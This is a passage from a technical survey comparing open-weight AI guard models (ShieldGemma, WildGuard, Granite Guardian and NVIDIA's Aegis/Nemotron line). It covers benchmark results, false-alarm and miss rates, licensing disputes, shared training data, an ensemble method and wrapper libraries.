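Models have less of an advantage on their own makers' tests when they classify replies. On WildGuard's test, the Aegis 2.0 model scored 0.757 and WildGuard 0.754. The Aegis 2.0 model may have done well there because its reply labels came from a jury of language models that NVIDIA chose for its agreement with WildGuard. On the Aegis 2.0 test, the Aegis 2.0 model still led, with 0.866 to WildGuard's 0.835.

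Ghosh and colleagues describe the Aegis 2.0 model and WildGuard as on par overall, with averages of 0.808 and 0.828 over four tests. However, they note that three of the tests resemble WildGuard's training data. On the fourth, OpenAI Moderation, the Aegis 2.0 model scored 0.770 and WildGuard 0.721.

### WildGuard as a filter for a chat model

The Tulu 2 experiment tested how guard models work alongside a chat model, which F1 does not measure. It compared WildGuard, Llama Guard 2, MD-Judge, and the Defensive and Permissive Aegis models. If the guard model flagged either the prompt or the reply, the user got a refusal instead of Tulu 2's answer. GPT-4 then judged whether each final answer complied or refused.

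| Guard model | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Aegis Defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% |
| Aegis Permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |

WildGuard cut the number of successful attacks from about 1,600 out of 2,000 to about 50 and caused one extra refusal among the 250 harmless prompts. No other guard model did nearly as well on both measures. Llama Guard 2 refused almost as few harmless prompts, but more than half of the attacks got past it.

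This test also favors WildGuard, because the attacks came from WildTeaming, the method that supplied the adversarial prompts in WildGuard's training data. The other guard models weren't trained on such prompts. The result is good evidence that a guard model can stop a kind of attack it has trained on, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle attacks made with other methods.

The same experiment included a version of Tulu 2 trained on WildTeaming data. Without a guard model, 2.3% of harmful prompts succeeded against it and it refused 1.2% of harmless ones, rates similar to those of the original Tulu 2 with WildGuard. Adding WildGuard to the retrained model reduced successful attacks to 0.7% and raised refusals of harmless prompts to 1.7%. A filter is therefore most useful to developers who cannot retrain their chat model, though it still helps a little when they can.

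### Tests from late 2025 and 2026

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, October 2025) presents a rival guard model and compares it with older ones on six English prompt tests. The average F1 scores were 0.871 for the new model, 0.842 for NemoGuard-8B (NVIDIA's release of the Aegis 2.0 model), 0.836 for WildGuard and 0.720 for ShieldGemma 9B. The comparison is not fully independent, because Wang and Li appear to have copied many of the older models' scores from the makers' published figures. Those scores match to the last digit, including the two that Google obtained by choosing the best threshold.

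On Chinese translations of ToxicChat and WildGuard's test, NemoGuard-8B's F1 fell from 0.756 to 0.510 and from 0.816 to 0.607, respectively, while WildGuard's fell by only 0.05 and 0.07. A small difference between models in English can therefore become a large one in another language. NVIDIA has since trained a multilingual successor to NemoGuard-8B.

The software company ServiceNow tested later versions of Granite Guardian in *AprielGuard* (December 2025), which introduced a guard model of the same name. The tests used 11 public datasets of harmful content with 44,699 items, 10 datasets of attacks with 18,073 items, and 4,326 simulated records of AI agents carrying out tasks with software tools. The table shows the percentage of harmful or adversarial items that each model caught, then the percentage of other items it wrongly flagged.

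| Model | Harmful content | Attacks | Harm in agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 52 / 7 | 24 / 6 | 3 / 0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 86 / 13 | 81 / 16 | 86 / 83 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 90 / 15 | 81 / 12 | 28 / 1 |
| AprielGuard 8B | 89 / 11 | 92 / 11 | 77 / 2 |

On ordinary harmful content, Granite Guardian 3.3 had an F1 of 0.87, close to the scores of two newer models, AprielGuard (0.88) and Qwen3Guard (0.89). ShieldGemma scored only 0.65. ServiceNow, which makes AprielGuard, ran this test and had an interest in beating IBM's model, so Granite Guardian's good result is fairly persuasive.

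On the agent records, however, Granite Guardian 3.2 flagged nearly everything, safe or not, while version 3.3 missed most of the harmful ones. ServiceNow wrote this test and trained AprielGuard on similar records, so the size of AprielGuard's lead is doubtful. Still, the results give little reason to rely on either Granite version for checking such records.

When Granite Guardian 3.3 wrote out its reasoning, its F1 on harmful content fell from 0.87 to 0.86, and the share of attacks it caught fell from 81% to 69%.

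The newest Granite Guardian in any of these later comparisons is version 3.3, and the newest NVIDIA model is NemoGuard-8B. None of the comparisons includes the guard models that NVIDIA now sells under the Nemotron name.

### Specialist language and mismatched taxonomies

In *ExpGuard*, published in March 2026, Choi and colleagues studied harm that only an expert would notice. One of their prompts is a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so answering would help someone deceive investors or lenders. The test has 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. Three language models labelled the items, and authors with banking experience checked the financial ones.

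For prompts, F1 was 0.844 for WildGuard, 0.829 for the first-generation Aegis Defensive model and 0.173 for ShieldGemma 9B. ShieldGemma scored 0.024 on the financial prompts alone. Fraud and bad professional advice are outside the four main harms it covers, so it was unlikely to flag them. For replies, F1 was 0.872 for Aegis Defensive and 0.774 for WildGuard.

ExpGuard scored 0.933 on prompts, 8.9 points ahead of WildGuard. When Choi and colleagues retrained it without the specialist data, it scored 0.853, almost the same as WildGuard. Nearly all of its lead therefore came from training on the kind of data in the test. This is an unusually direct measurement of the advantage a model has in its makers' own test.

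Choi and colleagues also disguised harmful prompts with four published jailbreak methods. Llama Guard 3 and the Aegis models sometimes caught more of the disguised prompts than of the originals. The researchers suspect that these models missed the prompts' specialist meaning but detected the odd form of an attack. If so, a high detection rate on jailbreaks does not prove that a guard model can interpret the user's request.

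The largest mismatch appears in *HoloAegis* (August 2026, revised in September). Li, Liu and colleagues ran ShieldGemma 2B and WildGuard on the same items from three datasets. Their first version used averages from different papers, which they withdrew because the figures were not comparable.

| Dataset | ShieldGemma 2B, AUC | WildGuard, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.862 | 0.963 |
| XSTest (harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with harmful counterparts) | 0.798 | 0.982 |
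| HarmBench (requests for harmful behaviour) | 0.340 | 0.789 |

ShieldGemma's AUC of 0.340 is worse than guessing, because it means the model ranked the harmful item above the harmless one in only about a third of pairs. Li and colleagues explain that HarmBench includes copyright violations, phishing and psychological manipulation, which ShieldGemma's taxonomy does not cover. A request for the full text of a copyrighted book, for example, breaks none of the Google policies it was given, so a low score is correct under those policies.

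This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because if ShieldGemma could not detect these harms, its AUC should be near 0.5. An AUC of 0.340 means it often scored harmless items higher than harmful ones. The result also depends on which harmless items were used for comparison, since HarmBench's standard prompt set contains only harmful requests.

Other tests of ShieldGemma on HarmBench disagree too. ServiceNow found that the 9B model caught 84% of the harmful prompts. Choi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.598, which corresponds to catching about 43% if every prompt is harmful, since precision is then 1. A single benchmark score for ShieldGemma is hard to interpret without knowing the policies and threshold used.

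### False alarms, misses and general-purpose models

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, September 2026) compared four guard models with general-purpose language models on six public datasets, each with about 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. It separated the two kinds of error that F1 combines.

| Model | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B (first generation) | 18.7% | 16.7% |
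| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Six general-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |

WildGuard best balances catching harm with avoiding false alarms, though its average and Aegis's each include a dataset that overlaps with the model's own training data. ShieldGemma rarely raises a false alarm but misses half of the harmful content overall and most of it in BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 harm categories.

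General-purpose models vary widely around their average. On the same six datasets, Gemma 2 9B, the model from which Google made ShieldGemma 9B, wrongly flagged about 28% of harmless items but missed only 8% of harmful ones. Hu asked it to flag unsafe content in general, so it could also flag harms outside Google's policies. Qwen2.5-32B, which is more than four times the size of WildGuard, wrongly flagged about 20% and missed 9%. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer commercial model, wrongly flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4% on a slightly wider set of tests.

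These figures are not enough to decide whether a developer should use a guard model or prompt a general one. Most of the general models in the study are small and date from 2024, and their answers depended on the format of the question. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma's false alarms on WildGuard's data fell from 25% to 6%, and its misses rose from 12% to 30%.

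Half of Hu's items are harmful, but most real traffic is harmless. Suppose an application receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. At the rates in the table, WildGuard would catch about 89 of the harmful requests and wrongly flag 13.1% of the other 9,900, or about 1,297. ShieldGemma would catch about 50 and wrongly flag about 376. Only about 6% of WildGuard's flags and 12% of ShieldGemma's would be correct.

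Which is better depends on the cost of each error. Hu gives a formula for the expected cost per request:

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, FA and Miss are the false-alarm and miss rates, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example, WildGuard catches 39 more harmful requests than ShieldGemma but raises 921 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice only if one miss is worse than about 23 false alarms. That could easily be true for instructions on building a weapon, but is unlikely for mild profanity.

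A guard model's error rates on benchmarks may differ from its rates in real traffic. Some of Hu's harmless items come from XSTest and were written to sound dangerous, so ordinary messages would probably cause fewer false alarms. Misses could be more common if attackers learn which guard model an application uses and adapt to it. A developer can measure both rates by labelling some of the application's own traffic. But if 1% of requests are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 10 harmful ones, too few to reliably distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 30%.

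## Licences, reused data and shared tools

All four families have open weights, so a company can run any of the models on its own machines. However, it may not be able to get the training data or use the model in a commercial product. The table shows the terms for the newest text model in each family.

| Family | Licence for the weights | Training data | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 1 | Google's Gemma terms, with a list of prohibited uses | Closed | Allowed within those terms |
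| WildGuard | Apache 2.0 | Public | Apache 2.0 allows it, but downloaders must agree to research use |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Apache 2.0 | IBM describes the sources; its documentation offers no dataset | Allowed |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (formerly Aegis) | OpenMDW-1.1 and Google's Gemma terms | Partly public | Allowed within those terms |

WildGuard's terms are the hardest to interpret. The *Model Card for WildGuard*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. However, anyone who downloads the model from Ai2 must tick a box agreeing to use it "for research purposes", after which Ai2 grants access automatically. A company's lawyers would have to decide which statement governs.

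NVIDIA builds its guard models on other companies' models, so those companies' terms apply alongside its own. The 8-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) comes with Meta's Llama 3.1 licence. The newer model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) comes with Google's Gemma terms, so Google's list of prohibited uses applies to it as well as to ShieldGemma.

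### The argument over WildGuard's data

A company that wants to train its own guard model, rather than filter messages with released weights, needs training data. Ghosh and colleagues argue in *AEGIS2.0* that no existing training set was fully suitable for commercial use. Google and Meta had not released the training data for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard. WildGuard's data were public, but GPT-4 had generated 85% of the training set, and OpenAI's terms restrict commercial use of text generated by its models.

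Ghosh and colleagues raise the same objection to data linked less directly to OpenAI. The replies in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, which was trained on output from OpenAI models. The replies in ToxicChat come from Vicuna, which was trained on conversations from the website ShareGPT. Ghosh and colleagues compare four training sets and judge only their own to be suitable for commercial training. They also found few examples of child sexual abuse or of suicide and self-harm in WildGuard's data, which is a reason to build a new dataset regardless of the licence.

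Licensing also explains why they labelled replies with a jury of language models, chosen for its agreement with WildGuard, instead of using WildGuard itself.

Their reading of OpenAI's terms is open to dispute. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that the terms are a contract with the account holder and do not bind people who later obtain the generated data. Under this reading, OpenAI's terms bound Ai2 but do not bind a company that downloads WildGuard's data. This is a blogger's interpretation, not a court ruling, so a large company might still avoid the risk. Aegis 2.0 also depends on a vendor's terms, since Google's Gemma 2 generated its 5,200 synthetic refusals.

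Other developers have made good use of WildGuard's openness. Ai2 released the code, the model and 92,000 labelled examples. Stepanov and Smechov (2026), in *Opir*, describe several projects that followed:

- PolyGuard's developers built on these data to make a training set of 1.91 million samples in 17 languages.
- ServiceNow used them in training AprielGuard.
- Stepanov and Smechov trained their own small, fast classifiers on parts of both WildGuard's and Aegis 2.0's data.

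NVIDIA's concern about GPT-4's terms has therefore not kept other companies away from the data.

### What the families took from one another

All four training sets include material from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations. The developers have also reused work from each other and from Llama Guard. NVIDIA made two of its first three Aegis models by training Llama Guard further, and IBM adapted WildGuard's instruction for writing harmless prompts that look harmful. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* recommends a prompt that opens with the same two sentences as WildGuard's. Developers who use it therefore ask the model whether the reply is a refusal, although the answer format has no place for the answer.

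NVIDIA built this 4-billion-parameter model on Google's Gemma 3, which is also the basis of ShieldGemma 2. It trained the model on explanations written by other open models, including Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA used a Qwen model and a Gemma model to write replies and to label some of the synthetic data, although people annotated much of the rest.

Guard models with common ancestors may make the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of running two and blocking whatever either one flags. Suppose each model misses 10% of harmful messages. If their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful messages get past both. If the models share half their misses, 5% do.

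This risk is an inference from how the companies built the models, not a measured result. Models that share some training data can still behave differently. ShieldGemma and WildGuard were both trained partly on HH-RLHF, but ShieldGemma missed far more harmful items than WildGuard in Hu's comparison. A developer can measure the overlap in their errors by running both models on the same labelled messages and counting the harmful ones that both miss.

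### The Aegis ensemble

In the first Aegis paper, Ghosh and colleagues proposed using several guard models together and learning from feedback which one to trust. The method comes from a field called online learning with experts. It works as follows:

1. Each guard model starts with a weight of 1.
2. When a message arrives, every model judges it safe or unsafe.
3. The system picks one model at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and uses that model's verdict.
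4. A reviewer gives the correct verdict.
5. The system lowers the weight of each model that was wrong.

The last step uses this formula:

$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}$$

Here w is the weight of model i at message t, ℓ is the model's loss on that message, and η sets how fast the weights change. Ghosh and colleagues set η to 0.05. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, models with 10, 20 and 40 mistakes have weights of 0.61, 0.37 and 0.14, and the system picks them 55%, 33% and 12% of the time.

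Regret is the system's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. For T messages and K models, the method's expected regret is mathematically guaranteed to grow no faster than √(T log K), even in the worst case. With 100 times as many messages, this limit is only 10 times as high, so the average extra loss per message shrinks towards zero.

Running every model on every message would be expensive, and human reviewers are not always available, so Ghosh and colleagues propose alternating between two phases. In a short adaptation phase, reviewers give feedback until the system has settled on the best model. That model then runs alone for a much longer period while staff monitor it, and the cycle repeats. Staff can add models or replace weak ones during the process.

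Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on texts from the OpenAI Moderation dataset, fed in one at a time, with GPT-4 in place of the human reviewer. Its performance approached that of the best single model. The basic version found this model early, but it would be slow to switch if the model later got worse. A second version, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as adding random noise to the weights, did better when the best model changed over time. They also expect the noise to make it harder for an attacker to know which model will judge a message. However, their formula for this version adds the same constant to every weight, so it does not show where the randomness enters.

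Because GPT-4 gave the feedback, the system learned to favour the model whose verdicts most closely matched GPT-4's, which was not necessarily the most accurate one. The method also selects a single verdict instead of combining the models' verdicts, so if every model misses some kind of attack, the ensemble misses it too. This is a concern for the first Aegis models because two of the three are versions of Llama Guard trained on the same NVIDIA data. NVIDIA's overviews of its later guard models describe single models and do not mention the ensemble.

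### Software that runs different guard models

Each family has its own output format, so developers who switch models normally have to rewrite some code. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) presents any-guardrail, an open-source library from Mozilla.ai, as a way to avoid this. The library supports at least one model from each of the four families and converts their outputs into a common record. The record's main field, `valid`, is true if the text passes and false otherwise.

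The conversion differs by model. According to Mozilla.ai's *WildGuard* page, `valid` is false if either the user's request or the reply is harmful. The refusal label is separate and doesn't affect `valid`. If a user asks how to rob a bank and the assistant declines, `valid` is still false, so a developer who checks only that field could block a good refusal.

According to Mozilla.ai's *GraniteGuardian* page, a "yes" from Granite Guardian sets `valid` to false, so developers must word their own criteria as violations. With the criterion "the reply is polite", the library would reject polite replies. The common record also lacks any information that the model does not provide, so a developer who moves from ShieldGemma to WildGuard loses the adjustable threshold.

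A common interface makes models easier to compare. Mozilla.ai ran WildGuard and NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same tests. The NVIDIA model's results are on the *Nemotron Content Safety* page. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, WildGuard raised false alarms on 1.2% and NVIDIA's model on 26%. On OR-Bench, which also includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, WildGuard's false-alarm rate was higher, at 78.9% against 67.4% for NVIDIA's model. Developers therefore can't rely on a single false-alarm rate for either model. Mozilla.ai puts a warning sign beside WildGuard's score on WildGuard's data and beside the NVIDIA model's score on Aegis data, because each model was trained on data from the same source as the test.

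NVIDIA's open library, NeMo Guardrails, coordinates the checks around a chat model. It supports the company's 8-billion-parameter guard model, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning Deployment* gives instructions for the smaller one. The library can also run on other companies' platforms, as Geada's *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (2026) demonstrates. NVIDIA's website also hosts a competitor's guard model, IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B* (2024), with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it.

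Even with shared software, the same policy may produce different verdicts in different languages. Pakzad and a colleague wrote guardrail policies in English and Farsi for chatbots that advise refugees and asylum seekers. The guardrails sometimes gave different scores depending on which language the policy was written in. They also often approved replies they could not verify, such as claims that a charity exists.

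### ROOST and MLCommons

The guard model families share no taxonomy, and the two organisations best placed to provide one have had little visible effect on them. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord launched in February 2025 with $28 million. It offers free moderation software, including Osprey, which helps platforms investigate abuse.

ROOST also runs a Model Community for open safety models, which it launched alongside OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. By November 2026 it had announced the addition of models from Mistral, Roblox and several smaller developers, but none from the four families, even though Google, which develops ShieldGemma, is a founder of ROOST.

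Ghosh and colleagues built the core list of categories for Aegis 2.0 from the overlap among those used by OpenAI, Google's Perspective API, Llama Guard and the safety benchmark of MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* refers to the company's own catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas. Borrowing categories helps explain why sexual content and violence appear in every model family's list.

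### Versions up to late 2026

Google has not replaced its 2024 text models, and its *ShieldGemma* page, updated in January 2026, still lists ShieldGemma 1 for text. ShieldGemma 2, from April 2025, checks only images, and only for sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. ShieldGemma 2 keeps the text models' adjustable threshold because, according to the paper *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), applications differ in how much risk they can accept, and some existing image classifiers answer only "safe" or "unsafe".

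IBM has released new versions of Granite Guardian regularly, from 3.0 in October 2024 to the newest, 4.1, in April 2026. In results from IBM (2026), F1 on safety tests fell slightly between versions 3.3 and 4.1, from 0.81 to 0.79. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to positive and negative cases, rose from 0.74 to 0.79 for detecting faulty tool calls and from 0.458 to 0.844 for checking whether replies follow several instructions at once. IBM seems to be turning its guard model into a general judge of replies.

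NVIDIA has changed both the names and the base models of its line.

| Model | Date | Base model | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis Defensive and Permissive | 2024 | Llama Guard | First Aegis taxonomy |
| NemoGuard 8B | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Aegis 2.0 data |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | August 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nine languages |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | November 2025 | Gemma 3 4B | Explanations and developers' own policies |
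| Nemotron 3 Content Safety | March 2026 | Gemma 3 4B | Images |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | June 2026 | Gemma 3 4B | Images and developers' own policies in one model, 12 languages |

The Aegis 2.0 dataset also has a new name, the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, as Stepanov and Smechov point out. This matters when comparing test scores, because a model trained on the Nemotron dataset has an advantage on the Aegis 2.0 test.

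WildGuard appears to have no direct successor. Ai2 still describes the English-only 2024 model, built on Mistral 7B, and mentions no newer version. PolyGuard extends WildGuard's data to more languages, but it is built partly on Qwen models.

Newer competitors include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Mistral's Shieldstral. Qwen3Guard is built on Qwen 3, and some versions generate a verdict as text while others work as ordinary classifiers. Mistral released Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model for text and images, in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, and presents it as an alternative to "one frozen taxonomy" for every product. As with ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, the developer supplies the rule, in this case as a question such as whether the content promotes physical violence. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built it to screen its own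 training data and to moderate Vibe, one of its products.
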